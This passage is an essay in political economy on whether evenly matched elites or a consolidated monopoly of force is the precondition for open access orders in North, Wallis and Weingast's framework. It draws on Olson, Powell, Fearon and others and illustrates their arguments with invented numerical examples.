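# Elite parity or concentrated coercion: which comes first in the making of open access orders

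## The two requirements and why they seem to conflict

Most societies in recorded history have kept order through privilege. A few powerful people controlled the land, trade, temples and soldiers and shut everyone else out. They mostly left one another alone, because war would have cost them the income from their privileges. In a small number of societies today, any citizen may start a firm, a party or a church under the same rules as anyone else. Economic historians have long asked how a society moves from the first kind of order to the second.

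One influential answer comes from the economic historians Douglass North and John Wallis and the political scientist Barry Weingast, who outlined it in *A Conceptual Framework for Interpreting Recorded Human History* (2006) and developed it into a book, *Violence and Social Orders* (2009). They call the society of privilege a limited access order and its counterpart an open access order. They also call the limited access order the natural state, because they regard it as the usual human response to violence once groups outgrow the hunter-gatherer band. By the book's count, about 25 countries, with 15 percent of the world's people, had become open access orders.

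Their account seems to contain two conflicting requirements. Privilege keeps the peace only while no group in the elite can crush the others, which suggests that open access, too, must start from evenly matched elites. Yet in their account, a single organization must also control every soldier and weapon in the country before the change to open access can begin.

The two orders differ in how often and how severely their economies shrink. In the book, North and colleagues compare growth in 184 countries between 1950 and 2004. Rich countries, excluding the oil states, grew in 84 percent of years, by an average of 3.88 percent in those years. Countries with incomes below $20,000 a head grew in only 66 percent of years, though by a faster average of 5.35 percent. In years when their economies shrank, they lost an average of 4.88 percent, compared with 2.33 percent for the rich countries. North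 and colleagues take this as a sign that open access orders cope better with shocks, but it is a correlation, and they don't claim to have tested their theory with it. They describe the theory as a conceptual framework and their historical cases as illustrations.

### Rents as the reason not to fight

The theory starts from a thought experiment in which two specialists in violence live near each other, each with a few clients to protect. Each is the other's greatest danger. If they agree to disarm, whoever puts down his weapons first may be killed by the other. So both keep fighting, although both would do better in peace.

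Income gives the specialists a reason to keep the peace. Suppose each recognizes the other's right to the land, labor and capital he already controls. People produce more in peacetime, so each specialist's holdings yield more than they did during the war. The extra is a rent, meaning income above what the owner of an asset would need to keep it in its present use. (In the book's example, a woman who would take a job at $10 an hour and receives $15 earns a rent of $5 an hour.) A specialist who attacks loses that rent, and his neighbor knows it. This makes the promise not to attack a credible commitment, one that others believe because the promiser would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. Both men stay armed, because each needs his soldiers to hold off the other and to control his own clients.

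The original argument has no equations, but its condition is easy to put in symbols. Let V be what a specialist expects from peace, W the value of holding everything after a victory, p his chance of winning and C his losses from the war. He keeps the peace as long as V is at least pW − C. In an invented example, the two territories are worth 100 together, the specialists split that evenly, and each would lose 30 in a war. At even odds, fighting is worth 20 to either side, against 50 from peace. At 70 percent odds, it is worth 40 to the stronger one, which is still less than he gets from peace. War matches peace only when his chances reach 80 percent.

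According to the working paper, the balance of violence "need not be perfect", since even a winner who takes everything may end up poorer than if he had not fought. Elite parity therefore means that no faction can expect to overpower the others without unacceptable losses, even if their armies are unequal. A faction is a group within the elite that has its own interests and resources.

In a footnote to that remark, North and colleagues concede that if the winner could be sure no new rival would emerge, he would do better to destroy the other specialist and impose peace alone. They reply that another specialist always arises, but they give no argument for this. In the symbols above, future rivals lower W and so reduce the temptation to fight. If one side could win and then keep newcomers down for good, rents would no longer restrain it.

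The model starts with two armed men and extends to a whole society. The specialists grant a trader the sole right to trade across the border, a priest the sole right to lead worship, and so on through every valuable activity. Each grant creates a rent, whose holder wants the arrangement to last. The result is the dominant coalition, the powerful individuals and organizations whose agreement holds a limited access order together. One of its most valuable privileges is the right to form organizations whose contracts the state will enforce. Most members command no troops, so each attaches himself to someone who does, in case civil war breaks out.

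An elite coalition cannot grow without limit, because each new member adds less to its chances of survival than the last, leaves less of the rents for the others, and makes it easier to ignore any one member's threat to leave. That threat secures the members' rights. Peasants and laborers have no comparable threat, so they have little reason to believe what the written law promises them.

The bargain is never settled permanently, because prices shift, harvests fail, and factions' armies grow. A faction that has become stronger demands a bigger share, and peace depends on its getting one. In the numerical example, a specialist whose odds have risen to 90 percent would gain 60 by fighting, so half the income no longer satisfies him, but 65 would. His weaker neighbor expects only a loss from war and would be better off conceding that amount. Since war wastes resources, there is some division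 that both sides should prefer to fighting. The authors argue that violence breaks out when negotiations fail because the parties misjudge one another's strength, and because privileges often can't be divided into amounts small enough to trade. Income has to follow military power, and the authors call this match between economic and political power the double balance.

### Open access and the conditions for reaching it

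An open access order keeps the peace partly by letting any group that meets the stated requirements form a company, a union or a party. Rents still appear, but newcomers soon compete them away. Politicians cannot easily buy loyalty with monopolies, and thousands of independent organizations notice when a government breaks the rules. The rules are impersonal, meaning that their content and enforcement are the same for everyone they cover. The state, which alone may use force, backs these rules. In the working paper, North and colleagues call that monopoly necessary but not sufficient for an open access order.

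No coalition sets out to abolish itself, so any explanation of the transition to open access has to begin with steps that benefit people who live on privilege. The authors identify three such steps, the doorstep conditions. A society that has taken them may go on to open access, but many do not.

*Rule of law for elites* requires courts to apply the law to the powerful without bias, though the law may still rank a duke above a squire. English land law is the book's main example. Over about five centuries, it replaced a tangle of personal tenures with a single set of rights shared by all elite landowners. Parliament completed the process in 1660. Owners who hold the same right have a common reason to defend it, because a ruling against one sets a precedent against them all.

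*Organizations that outlive their members.* Unlike a partnership, a corporation continues after a member dies. The state must also outlast its rulers, because a government whose promises lapse when the ruler dies cannot guarantee a company meant to outlive him. Rome under the emperors did not meet this requirement. Its offices lasted for centuries, but successors ignored emperors' wills, and an agreement with one emperor did not bind the next.

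The book calls political control of the military "consolidated control." One organization must hold all the country's military resources and answer to political authority, and there must be believable conventions about when anyone may use force against members of the coalition. A country with a professional army under a civilian cabinet does not meet this standard if the cabinet needs the army's active support to stay in office, or if the generals choose their own chiefs. According to the book, neither Britain nor France met it until some time in the eighteenth century.

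Together these conditions let members of the elite deal with strangers. A merchant no longer has to ask which armed patron backs a customer, or what will happen to the contract if the patrons go to war. Once such dealings are profitable, letting in a few more people can be profitable too. In the 1810s Massachusetts taxed bank capital to keep new banks out, and the state found that the tax brought in more than the dividends on its shares in the protected banks. It sold the shares and let banks form freely. By the early 1830s the tax supplied more than half of the state's revenue. Nobody there had intended to open access, and on this account most of the change comes from steps that insiders take for their own benefit.

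### Where the requirements collide

The military condition, consolidated control of force, is hard to reconcile with the story of the two specialists. In the story, a promise holds because the man who receives it has an army, and consolidation takes that army away.

North and colleagues write in the working paper that a coalition will rarely let one group hold all its arms, because factions without soldiers could not defend themselves and the armed group would take the entire surplus. The double balance implies the same result, since if income follows military power, a group with all the power ends up with all the income. Factions that foresee this outcome arm themselves. Attempts to concentrate force therefore tend to disperse it again, and a limited access order depends on that dispersal for what stability it has.

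A faction may still succeed in seizing everything. The book argues that the result would very likely be "a tyranny, not a society on the doorstep", and that it probably would not last, since the disarmed factions would have no reason to trust any promise made to them. That doubt looks too strong. The book itself names the Soviet Union as a limited access order that consolidated control of its military, and the Soviet state lasted for decades. A tyranny with a unified army can evidently last a long time. This makes the problem worse, because we can't expect a bad consolidation to correct itself soon.

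Dropping the condition would not help either. Where force stays dispersed, a contract between clients of different armed patrons is only as safe as the peace between those patrons, so elites go on dealing mainly within their own networks even if they have good courts and durable companies. An open access order also requires the state to have a monopoly of force. The coalition therefore has to give up the dispersed force that made its old promises believable before the replacement has proved itself. The working paper calls this condition the "most problematic" of the doorstep conditions, and in the book North and colleagues still rank it as apparently the hardest to attain. Their solution relies on civilian organizations rich and independent enough to punish misuse of the army without having armies of their own.

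This tension leads to two readings of the theory. The real precondition for open access is evenly matched elites in the parity reading and a consolidated monopoly of force in the concentration reading.

North, Wallis and Weingast accept neither in that form. They never list elite parity as a doorstep condition, in the paper or in the book. The parity reading is an inference from the two-specialist model and from passages such as the book's discussion of early republican thought, where factions refrain from violence because equally powerful factions would oppose them. The strongest statement of the idea is outside their work, in Olson's (1993) *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, which traced the origins of democracy to stalemates in which no leader could make himself dictator. In their book, North, Wallis and Weingast also warn against the simplest version of the idea, observing that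 all natural states have a balance of interests but lack open access.

The concentration reading is closer to the text, since consolidated control is on the list of conditions. But the list includes two other conditions, and in the working paper consolidated control depends on both, because without courts and lasting organizations nobody outside the army could hold the army to its word. Calling consolidated control *the* precondition therefore also goes beyond the text.

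### Necessary, sufficient and first

Arguments between the two readings often go wrong because they run three separate questions together.

A condition is necessary if open access cannot arise, or cannot survive, without it. North, Wallis and Weingast claim that no open access order exists without a state monopoly of force, and that no society makes the transition without all the doorstep conditions, which include consolidated control of the military. A single clear case of open access under dispersed armies would refute the first claim. They do not claim that elite parity is necessary, so anyone who thinks it is needs a separate argument.

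Sufficiency is easier to settle, because the authors' own evidence shows that neither condition is sufficient. The Soviet Union had unified force but no open access. Balanced factions have been common for millennia, and nearly all of them kept sharing privileges. Even a society that meets every doorstep condition may stall or slip back, and the authors say that nothing about the doorstep implies success.

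Between the working paper and the book, North and colleagues changed their emphasis on which condition comes first. In the working paper, the conditions build on one another, and control of the military requires the other two. In the book, they present that order as what happened in the first countries to reach open access, and they say it is unclear whether it had to happen that way. They mention modern Mexico, which has chartered corporations of indefinite life but still cannot guarantee the rule of law to the elites who own them.

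Knowing that a condition is necessary does not show when it arose, because a necessary condition can be the last to arrive. Elite parity might matter only while factions are bargaining over who will command a common army, and might be gone by the time that army exists. The two requirements strictly contradict each other only if both must hold at the same time and parity means equal armed strength rather than equal wealth or organization. Histories that date each condition can show which came first. Comparisons of many countries at one moment are weaker evidence, partly because, according to the working paper, the same institution can support limited access in one country and open access in another.

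## How evenly matched elites come to prefer rules that favour none of them

Powerful groups that cannot defeat one another can live in peace by dividing the privileges among themselves and keeping everyone else out. The parity reading therefore has to explain why they would instead choose rules that apply to all of them alike. The best-known explanation comes from the economist Olson, who asked how democracy could grow out of autocracy without help from abroad.

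### Stalemate and scrambled groups

Olson set aside countries such as Germany, Japan and Italy, where the democracies that won the Second World War more or less demanded the new institutions. He also rejected the idea that people overthrow a ruler because he treats them badly. In a country of a million people, a rebel bears all of his own risk but receives about a millionth of the benefit, so most people stay at home even under a brutal government. Olson argued that autocrats fall for other reasons, such as a succession crisis, and that another autocrat often follows.

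The leaders who bring down an autocrat have good reason to want his job. A ruler without rivals can set taxes at the rate that raises the most money and keep what remains after paying for order and public works. Olson called autocracy "a most profitable occupation" and observed that the leaders of most coups and upheavals have made themselves dictators. On this reasoning, the rare victor who doesn't become a dictator is the one who needs explaining.

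Olson argues that democracy becomes possible when accidents of history leave force and resources so dispersed that no leader or group can overpower all the others, so a victor cannot make himself dictator. The leaders need not believe in democracy. Each would rather be dictator but settles for a share of power because he cannot take all of it. Olson deduced this from self-interest, and he acknowledged that the Whig historians of Britain, and political scientists such as Robert Dahl and Tatu Vanhanen, had already inferred it from historical cases.

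A stalemate alone may instead lead rival leaders to split the country, with each ruling his own piece as an autocrat, much as China's warlords did in the 1920s. Olson thought two circumstances could prevent this. In the first, the contending groups are "scrambled together" over a wide area with clear outer borders. If every faction has followers in every town, no leader can draw a frontier around his own people. In the second, the leaders believe that a small state would not survive, perhaps because neighboring autocrats would attack it.

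Once division is impossible, the leaders can either go on with a war that nobody wins or agree to tolerate one another. From a truce, Olson reasoned forward in steps:

- Every group gains from peace and public works, so the leaders have a motive to agree on how to provide them.
- In peacetime, members of different groups can profit by making contracts with one another. Such a contract is worth little if the other side's leader decides the lawsuits, so all the groups have an interest in judges whom none of them controls.
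- Elections become tolerable because nobody knows in advance who will win, and because any group can ally with others to stop a rival from winning every time.

He read the English settlement of 1689 as a case of this kind.

A stalemate explains why no leader rules alone, but not why the leaders share power through general laws when they could simply divide offices, lands and monopolies among themselves. Olson explains this by the gains from contracts between groups, but he doesn't say how large the gains have to be. He also admits that few countries have become democracies entirely on their own, and that most English-speaking democracies owed so much to Britain that they offer no independent test of the argument.

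### A worked example

The size of those gains is decisive, as an example with invented numbers shows. Two factions, A and B, contest rents of 100 a year. A war would destroy 30, and the winner would take the remaining 70. If A's chance of winning is p, war is worth 70p to A and 70(1 − p) to B.

The factions can avoid the war by sharing privileges. Each insists on at least what it could expect from fighting, and they split the saved 30 equally. A then receives 70p + 15 and B receives 70(1 − p) + 15. At even odds, each receives 50.

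They can also avoid it by adopting impersonal rules that give neither faction privileges. Call the factions' combined income under the rules T, and suppose that each gets half. T may be more than 100, because members of the two factions can trade with each other and invest without a patron's permission. It may also be less than 100, because competition reduces the old rents and outsiders collect part of the new income.

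A prefers the rules if T/2 is at least 70p + 15, or equivalently if p is at most (T − 30)/140. B's condition is the same with 1 − p in place of p.

| Factions' total under the rules (T) | Each side's half | A prefers the rules if p is at most | Both sides accept the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 60 | 0.64 | if p is between 0.36 and 0.64 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.50 | only if p is exactly 0.50, where neither gains |
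| 90 | 45 | 0.43 | never |

Suppose two factions can either share privileges worth 100 in total or adopt open rules that give each of them half of T. When T is 120, the factions need to be only roughly equal for both to prefer open rules. When T is 100, whatever one faction gains by switching, the other loses. When T is 90, even perfectly matched factions both prefer to share privileges, because each gets 50 instead of 45. Parity therefore leads to an equal deal, but the factions agree on open rules only if those rules produce a larger total than privileges do.

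The same arithmetic implies that parity is unnecessary if the gains are large enough. Both factions accept the rules whenever p lies within (T − 100)/140 of one half. When T is 170, that range covers every possible value of p, so even a faction certain of victory would accept them.

Side payments could persuade a stronger faction to accept the rules, but only if the weaker faction could commit to keep paying. Suppose T is 120 and A has an 80 percent chance of winning a war. A gets 71 from privileges and 60 from the rules, so it refuses the rules, although they would raise B's income from 29 to 60. If B paid A 20 a year to accept them, both would be better off. But once A has given up its privileges, B can stop paying. A would not fight over the broken promise, because it would still get 60 from the rules and a war is worth only 56 to it. A expects this, so it keeps its privileges. Parity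 matters in this example because side payments are not credible and evenly matched factions can agree on the rules without them.

### Power has to match benefits

The example assumes that the factions reach an agreement. Political scientists have long disputed whether equal strength makes agreement between states more likely. One school holds that a balance of power restrains everyone's demands. Its opponents think peace is safer when one side is much stronger, because the weak side would be foolish to fight and the strong side can get what it wants without fighting. Statistical studies have found support for each view, and some have found no relationship.

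Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, used a bargaining model to argue that neither school was right. In the model, two states share a territory, and the first holds a fraction q of it. They take turns proposing a new division, and each can accept the other's offer, make a counteroffer or attack. Both know the probability p that the first state would win a war, but neither knows the other's cost of fighting.

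A state is dissatisfied if it expects more from fighting than from its present share. Since war is costly, at most one of two rival states can be dissatisfied. The satisfied state would avoid war if it knew its rival's costs, because it could offer just enough to make an attack pointless. As it does not know them, it must choose between a small offer, which its rival may answer with an attack, and a generous one that gives away more than necessary. Its best choice often carries some risk of war.

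Powell calculated that risk for a simple case in which the whole territory is worth 1 and each state thinks the other's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Let d be the absolute difference between p and q. The probability of war is d − d² until d reaches one half, and it stays at one quarter for larger differences. Two equally strong states that divide the territory 80 to 20 have a difference of 0.3, so they go to war with probability 0.21. If one state has an 80 percent chance of victory and holds 80 percent of the land, the probability is zero. The ceiling of one quarter depends on the assumed range of costs, but war is least likely where power matches benefits whatever the states believe about costs, as long as neither enjoys taking risks.

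This counts against the simplest version of the parity reading, since equal strength is neither necessary for peace nor enough to guarantee it. As the double balance implies, a strong faction with large privileges can coexist peacefully with a weak faction that has small ones. Powell's result still suggests a narrower role for parity. Factions that share privileges can adjust the division to their relative strength, whereas impersonal rules leave the division to markets and elections. If markets and elections give each side about half, the rules are safe only when each side also has about half of the military power.

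Identical rules need not produce identical incomes, however. A faction with better land, more skilled members or more voters will do better under them. In the earlier case where T is 120 and A has an 80 percent chance of winning, both factions prefer neutral rules to sharing privileges if A would earn between 60 and 75 percent of the total under those rules. So the factions can differ in strength, as long as each one's military strength is roughly in line with what it can earn when nobody has special rights. Elites that are equal in both respects meet this condition automatically, which may be why writers on the subject so often mention parity.

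A similar condition applies to elections. The political scientist Adam Przeworski argued that rival parties will obey election results out of self-interest if their chances of winning elections are good enough relative to their chances of winning a fight. Fearon (2006) formalized this argument in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*. Suppose that a rich party and a poor party compete for power, that seizing it by force destroys 30 percent of its value, and that the rich party would win a fight with probability p. Both parties accept elections if the rich party's chance of winning them is between 0.7p and 0.7p + 0.3. If the parties are equally likely to win a fight, that range is 35 to 65 percent. If the rich party controls the army and has a 90 percent chance of winning a fight, it must expect to win at least 63 percent of elections, or it will prefer a coup.

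### When one side grows stronger

Powell names the fixed military odds in his model as one of its main limitations. *A Theory of Power Wars* (Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari, 2020) allows power to change through fighting. It separates political power, which determines what a side can secure peacefully, from military power, which determines what it can take by force. Herrera and his colleagues too found that a mismatch between the two is a key cause of war.

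In the worked example, equal rules can outlast the parity that produced them, provided that the stronger faction can change them only by force. Suppose that matched factions adopt impersonal rules with a T of 120, so that each receives 60, and that A later grows stronger. Once A's chance of victory passes 64 percent, it would do better under a new division of privileges. But it has to threaten war to get one, and war is worth less than 60 to A until its chance of victory reaches about 86 percent. Between those points, A would prefer to replace the rules but can't credibly threaten to fight over them.

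The faction that expects to become weaker may be the greater danger to peace. In this example, the two are still equal, but B expects A's chance of victory to rise to 90 percent next year. War would then be worth 63 to A, more than the 60 it gets from the rules, so B expects A to insist on a return to privileges, which would give A 78 and B 22. If B waits, it gets 60 this year and 22 in each later year. If it attacks now, at even odds, it can expect 35 a year, assuming the war damage is permanent. Over three years, waiting brings B 104 and fighting 105, and each further year adds 13 to the advantage of fighting. A would promise to respect the rules to avoid this war, but B has no reason to believe a promise that A will want to break.

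A pact among elites therefore has to be firm enough for people to trust and flexible enough to survive changes in strength. *How to make democracy self-enforcing after civil war* applies the economics of organizations to this problem and describes a trade-off that designers of such pacts cannot avoid. It is therefore more pessimistic about what existing electoral institutions can do for peace. Impersonal rules help with some changes in strength. Because they don't assign anyone a fixed share, a faction whose businesses prosper can get richer without reopening the agreement, but a faction whose only growing asset is its army gains nothing from them.

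### Balanced elites that stay closed

A more basic difficulty is that the two specialists in violence in the model are roughly equal in strength, yet they end up with a limited access order. In the worked example's terms, they choose between war and privileges, and nothing in their situation raises T above 100.

van Bavel, Ansink and van Besouw (2017), in *Understanding the economics of limited access orders*, built a formal model in which parity is exact. All specialists in violence have the same abilities, and each decides whether to join the elite coalition or operate alone as a warlord. Members of the coalition respect one another's holdings and fight warlords together. Because their income is fairly secure, they limit their taxes so that producers have a reason to invest. Warlords may lose their land at any time, so they take everything produced on it. Specialists switch from one occupation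 to the other until both pay the same.

This makes restraint hard to sustain. Suppose the coalition takes 40 percent of output and a warlord takes all of it. Members then do better than warlords only if each controls more than two and a half times as much output as a warlord does. If the coalition cuts its tax to 25 percent, each member has to control more than four times as much. Lower taxes also encourage people to produce more, and the warlords share in the increase. As a result, some members leave the coalition. Van Bavel and colleagues found that the society ends up somewhere between a strong elite with high taxes and a weak elite with low taxes and many warlords. Better technology doesn't break the deadlock, because it leads the coalition to lower its taxes, which drives specialists out.

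In the model, matters can improve in two ways. The elite can cooperate more effectively, so that a fairly small coalition controls most of the output at a low tax rate. Or producers can form organizations that keep part of their output out of the specialists' reach. The benefit from these organizations rises at an increasing rate as they grow. Up to a point even the specialists earn more, because output rises by more than the producers withhold, and this may be one reason why armed elites tolerate the organizations for a while. If the producers shield all their output, the specialists' income falls to zero.

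Western Europeans founded thousands of guilds, towns and village communities of this sort from the eleventh century onward. Some became formidable, and at the Battle of the Golden Spurs in 1302, militias from Flemish guilds, towns and villages defeated the French king's feudal coalition and its 2,500 noble knights. Between the fifteenth and eighteenth centuries, princes with bigger armies overpowered many of these bodies, and the leaders of others joined the elite. Van Bavel and colleagues nevertheless argue that these bodies were crucial to the development of limited access orders. They suggest more tentatively that trade unions, cooperatives and political organizations played a similar part in the later transition to open access.

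If they are right, the strength of people outside the elite may matter more than the balance within it. The model can't settle the question, because it doesn't let the specialists adopt impersonal rules. It does show that a limited access order can be stable even when the specialists are perfectly equal.

Balance can even make a closed regime more durable. In *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (2013), Carles Boix and Milan Svolik studied dictators who share power with allies. The allies protect themselves with the threat of rebellion, but dictatorships are secretive, and allies often can't tell whether the dictator is keeping his side of the bargain. Councils, parties and legislatures let them check regularly, which makes a rebellion over a mistaken suspicion less likely. Boix and Svolik argue that these institutions work only while power is balanced enough that the allies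 could plausibly overthrow the dictator. If he becomes too strong, he can ignore the institutions. But according to *Revisiting the Relationship Between Legislative Power-Sharing and Autocratic Survival* (2025), empirical support for the idea that legislatures help autocrats share power credibly "remains limited".

Fearon raised a related objection to Przeworski's argument about elections. If two parties only need to share power in proportion to their strength, they could flip a weighted coin or take turns. If they can divide the benefits of office, it would be simpler still for one party to govern and give the other its share, with a fight as the penalty for cheating. On this view, elite parity explains why a bargain holds but not why anyone would bother with elections.

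In his own explanation, a ruler divides a sum of money each year among many citizens, and each citizen knows only what he received. If too few people protest at once, nobody else notices. The ruler can therefore cheat people one at a time, so in any peaceful outcome the citizens get nothing. Elections solve the problem because everyone can see whether the ruler has held one, and because the result combines what all the voters know. Citizens can then agree in advance to rebel if the ruler cancels an election or refuses to leave after losing.

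A few well-organized groups can do without this device. Each can gather information and stage a protest that others will notice, and Fearon suggested that this may describe oligarchies whose rulers depend on the army, industry and the trade unions. He also found stable outcomes in which the ruler pays only as many groups as it would take to remove him. Suppose that a ruler controls 100 a year and values next year's income at 90 percent of this year's. He must keep at least 10 a year, or he would do better to take all 100 once and lose office. Split equally among nine groups, the other 90 would give each group 10. But if any three groups can depose him, he can pay three of them 30 each and give the other six nothing. The six stay poor because they have not learned to act together, even if each is as strong as any group he pays.

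This exposes a weakness in Olson's third step. He counted on alliances to stop any one group from dominating elections, but groups can also use alliances to shut others out. With three equal factions, any two can combine against the third. Equality between factions thus gives little protection unless alliance partners keep changing, or unless excluding others harms the insiders more than it benefits them. Fearon's emphasis on visibility suggests one advantage of general rules over private bargains, though he doesn't draw this conclusion himself. Everyone can recognize a breach of a published rule, but outsiders may never hear of a broken promise about who gets the salt monopoly.

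Even a successful agreement among the powerful would complete only part of the transition. In North, Wallis and Weingast's (2009) account, relations within the dominant coalition first become impersonal, and the society then extends the same arrangements to the wider population. Olson's mechanism belongs to the first step. His definition of democracy requires competitive elections, social pluralism and the absence of autocracy, but not universal suffrage. He expected wider suffrage to follow because excluded groups had profitable dealings with voters and could make themselves hard to suppress, and he left the details to others. *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy* (Bidner, Francois and Trebbi, 2014) goes further. In its model, interactions among ruling elites are enough to produce transitions to elections, with no role for redistribution or the representation of voters. The model is meant to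 apply to hybrid regimes and weakly institutionalized countries as well as new democracies, which again suggests that rivalry among elites can bring about elections in places that remain far from open.

Olson's independent judges also need someone to enforce their rulings. In the same article, Olson wrote that contracts are seldom reliable without impartial courts that "can call upon the coercive power of the state". During a stalemate, the rival groups hold that power. A judge who rules against a faction with its own soldiers has to ask another faction to enforce the decision, which the losing side will regard as an attack. Matched elites may therefore prefer rules that favour none of them but be unable to live under them until there is an armed body that none of them controls.

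## How concentrated force is said to make rules enforceable, and the case against

According to the concentration reading, judges have no neutral force to enforce their rulings when traders and priests depend on rival armed patrons. Collecting a debt across factions may then mean asking one army to march against another. If one organization controls all the soldiers, that risk goes away. Any two people in the country can appeal to the same enforcer, so more of them find it worth dealing with strangers. The enforcer also no longer has to buy off armed rivals with monopolies, so it is free to apply one law to everybody. The early steps of this argument have much better support than the last one.

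Thomas Hobbes gave the classic version of this argument in *Leviathan* (1651). He reasoned that when two people agree to an exchange, the one who must perform first cannot be sure the other will follow unless both fear a power that can compel them. Everyone therefore gains by giving up private force to a single sovereign. The subjects make this agreement with one another and not with the sovereign, so he cannot break it. Wallis (2017) pointed out in *Governance and Violence* that the bargain depends on there being only one such ruler, who can enforce the law against everyone but himself.

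In his lecture *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), the German sociologist Max Weber defined the modern state as the community that successfully claims "the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" in a territory. Householders may defend themselves and companies may hire guards, but only as far as the state permits. Weber limited the definition to modern times because many earlier institutions, starting with the kin group, had used force as a matter of course. He also defined the state by its means rather than its aims, so the definition does not imply that a state with a monopoly of force will treat people alike. Later writers often add that claim. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2017* called the monopoly "a prerequisite for secure property rights and good institutions," and Wallis, who was writing a background paper for the report, objected.

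### The violence trap

*The Violence Trap* (Cox, North and Weingast 2019) explains why traders seldom build up enough commerce between factions on their own to make war too expensive for anyone to start. People invest in trade across factional lines only when they expect peace, and peace is fragile until a lot of that trade exists. A country can usually open access and curb predation only once its economy is fairly specialized and integrated, but it can rarely develop such an economy without those same reforms.

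An invented example shows how the trap works. A mill costs 100 to build and depends on grain from the other faction's territory. It returns 130 over its life if peace lasts and nothing if war breaks out, so it is worth building only if the chance of peace is above 77 percent. In a country with few such mills, a war would destroy little, so the factions fight readily and the chance of peace is only 60 percent. A mill there returns 78 on average, so nobody builds one. In a country full of mills, war would ruin both factions, so the chance of peace is 95 percent and a mill returns about 124 on average. Each situation sustains itself. One extra mill does not change the factions' plans, so the poor country can't escape the trap by adding mills one at a time.

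The trap also makes renegotiation more dangerous when wealth or military strength shifts. Cox and colleagues blame failed talks on misjudged strength and promises that nobody can trust, but also on the low cost of war in an unspecialized economy. By their count, the median regime in the developing world has a violent change of leader once every eight years. Whoever restores order faces an economy with little trade and several armed groups to satisfy. Their best response is to grant new privileges, which discourage trade again.

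Weingast (2017), in *Adam Smith's Theory of Violence and the Political Economics of Development*, found the same trap in Smith's history of feudal Europe. A lord who spent his surplus on soldiers could plunder a lord who had invested it. All the lords would have gained from an agreement to invest, but each would have had a reason to break it. Inheritance law also followed military needs, with estates passing whole to the eldest son because divided holdings would have been too small to defend. Weingast takes the history as Smith told it, regardless of later historians' views, so it is more useful as an illustration of the mechanism than as evidence that events went this way.

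The escape in Smith's story, however, does not depend on a monopoly of force. A king too weak to subdue the lords allied with the towns against them. He let the towns govern and defend themselves in return for taxes and military service. They grew rich once they could beat off the local lords and, Smith thought, the king as well. Each town's force was now clearly the strongest within its reach, but force across the kingdom was still dispersed, and the towns now held some of it too. Investors needed security before they would invest, but it did not have to come from one national army.

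### What the enforcer wants

Suppose a conqueror unifies the country with the mills and guarantees peace between the factions. The mill's owner no longer has to worry about the other faction, but the conqueror might confiscate the mill himself. If there is a 30 percent chance of that, the mill returns 91 on average and is still not worth building. The benefits of a single enforcer therefore depend on how he treats the people he protects.

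Olson, whose argument about stalemate supports the parity reading, also gave the best-known account of such a ruler. A roving bandit takes everything he finds, since the next bandit would take whatever he left. A "stationary bandit", who holds a territory alone, does better by taking a regular share and keeping other thieves out, because his victims then produce more. Olson's example was Feng Yuxiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed his subjects and suppressed roving bandits. Most of his subjects apparently preferred him to the roving bandits.

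Olson calculated how much this self-interest would lead a ruler to spend on public works. Suppose the ruler collects one third of any increase in his country's income. He pays the whole cost of a public work but receives a third of the benefit, so he spends until the last unit of spending adds three units to national income. The country would gain from further spending until the last unit added only one. The ruler would therefore build a road that costs 10 and raises income by 40, because he would receive about 13, but not one that costs 10 and raises income by 20, because he would receive less than 7. Olson still thought that the gains from replacing anarchy with such a ruler were often enormous.

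The same arithmetic applies to privileges. If a courtier offers 10 for a salt monopoly that would lower the country's income by 20, the ruler accepts, because he would lose less than 7 in taxes. He would keep the trade open only if the monopoly cost the country more than 30. Massachusetts was in that position when its tax on bank capital turned out to be worth more than its shares in protected banks. One flaw in the concentration argument is that a ruler without armed rivals doesn't need monopolies to keep the peace but can still profit from selling them.

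Concentrated force also leaves the ruler unable to make a believable promise. A mill worth 100 that earns 10 a year yields him a little over 3 a year in tax. He would need 30 years to collect in taxes what he could seize today, ignoring any investment that the seizure would scare away. Olson concluded that an autocrat who expects a short reign has good reason to confiscate, and a wise one might promise not to. But in an autocracy, by definition, the ruler can overrule any judge, so nobody can enforce the promise. Hobbes's sovereign cannot breach a contract because he never signed one, which gives investors little reason to trust him. The ruler loses too, because he would collect more tax if investors could trust him.

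### Why elites may prefer not to centralize

Olson's account begins after someone has gained the monopoly. Weingast notes that nearly all models of how the state developed assume a unified ruler from the start, so they cannot explain how a country with many armed groups comes to have one. Those who hold power also may not want to concentrate it. Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik (2016), in *The Political Agenda Effect and State Centralization*, built a model in which elites who could create a central state choose not to.

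The model has several regions, each with an elite that owns the output and citizens who may be able to threaten a revolt. The citizens of one region, picked at random, organize and can either confront their own elite alone or bring in citizens from other regions. The elites always do best by offering just enough to prevent a fight. The cheapest way to do this is with direct payments if the movement is local, and with public goods that benefit several regions at once, such as roads, if it is national.

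Suppose one unit of income makes half a unit of public goods, and people value public goods in another region at 80 percent of those at home. In a single region, citizens get 0.5 from a unit spent on public goods and 1 from a unit in cash, so they prefer cash. If five regions each spend a unit on public goods, every citizen gets 0.5 from their own region and 0.4 from each of the other four, for a total of 2.1. Victory is now worth more than twice as much for each unit won, so citizens put more into arming and organizing, and the elites have to concede more. Acemoglu and colleagues call this the political agenda effect.

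Citizens in a decentralized country may decide against a national movement. If they unite across regions, the elites will unite too, and the group that was already organized could end up with less than it would have won alone. Once the elites have pooled their strength by centralizing the state, citizens no longer have this reason to hold back. Elites who foresee this may keep their separate local powers and pay off one region at a time. They do so only for some values of the model's parameters, but within that range a rise in the value of public goods can make a central state less likely, even though it increases what citizens would gain from one.

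The model also implies that elites will centralize if a national movement already exists. Acemoglu and colleagues cite Malaya after the Second World War, where a communist rebellion led the authorities to build a strong central state. But the elites in the model all want the same thing, and none fears that another will command the army. The political agenda effect is therefore a separate obstacle, in addition to each faction's reluctance to disarm.

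### Trade between strangers without a monopoly

The concentration reading also underrates how well people can enforce agreements while force is dispersed. Wallis (2011), in *Politics, Economics, and Violence*, drew on the economic historian Avner Greif's work on medieval merchants. If someone in Hamburg cheated a trader from Genoa, the Genoese guild seized the goods of Hamburg merchants in Genoa, and Hamburg's guild did the same when a Genoese trader cheated someone from Hamburg. Both guilds profited from the trade and wanted it to continue, so each had a reason to make its own members behave. Merchants who had never met could therefore do business without a ruler over both cities.

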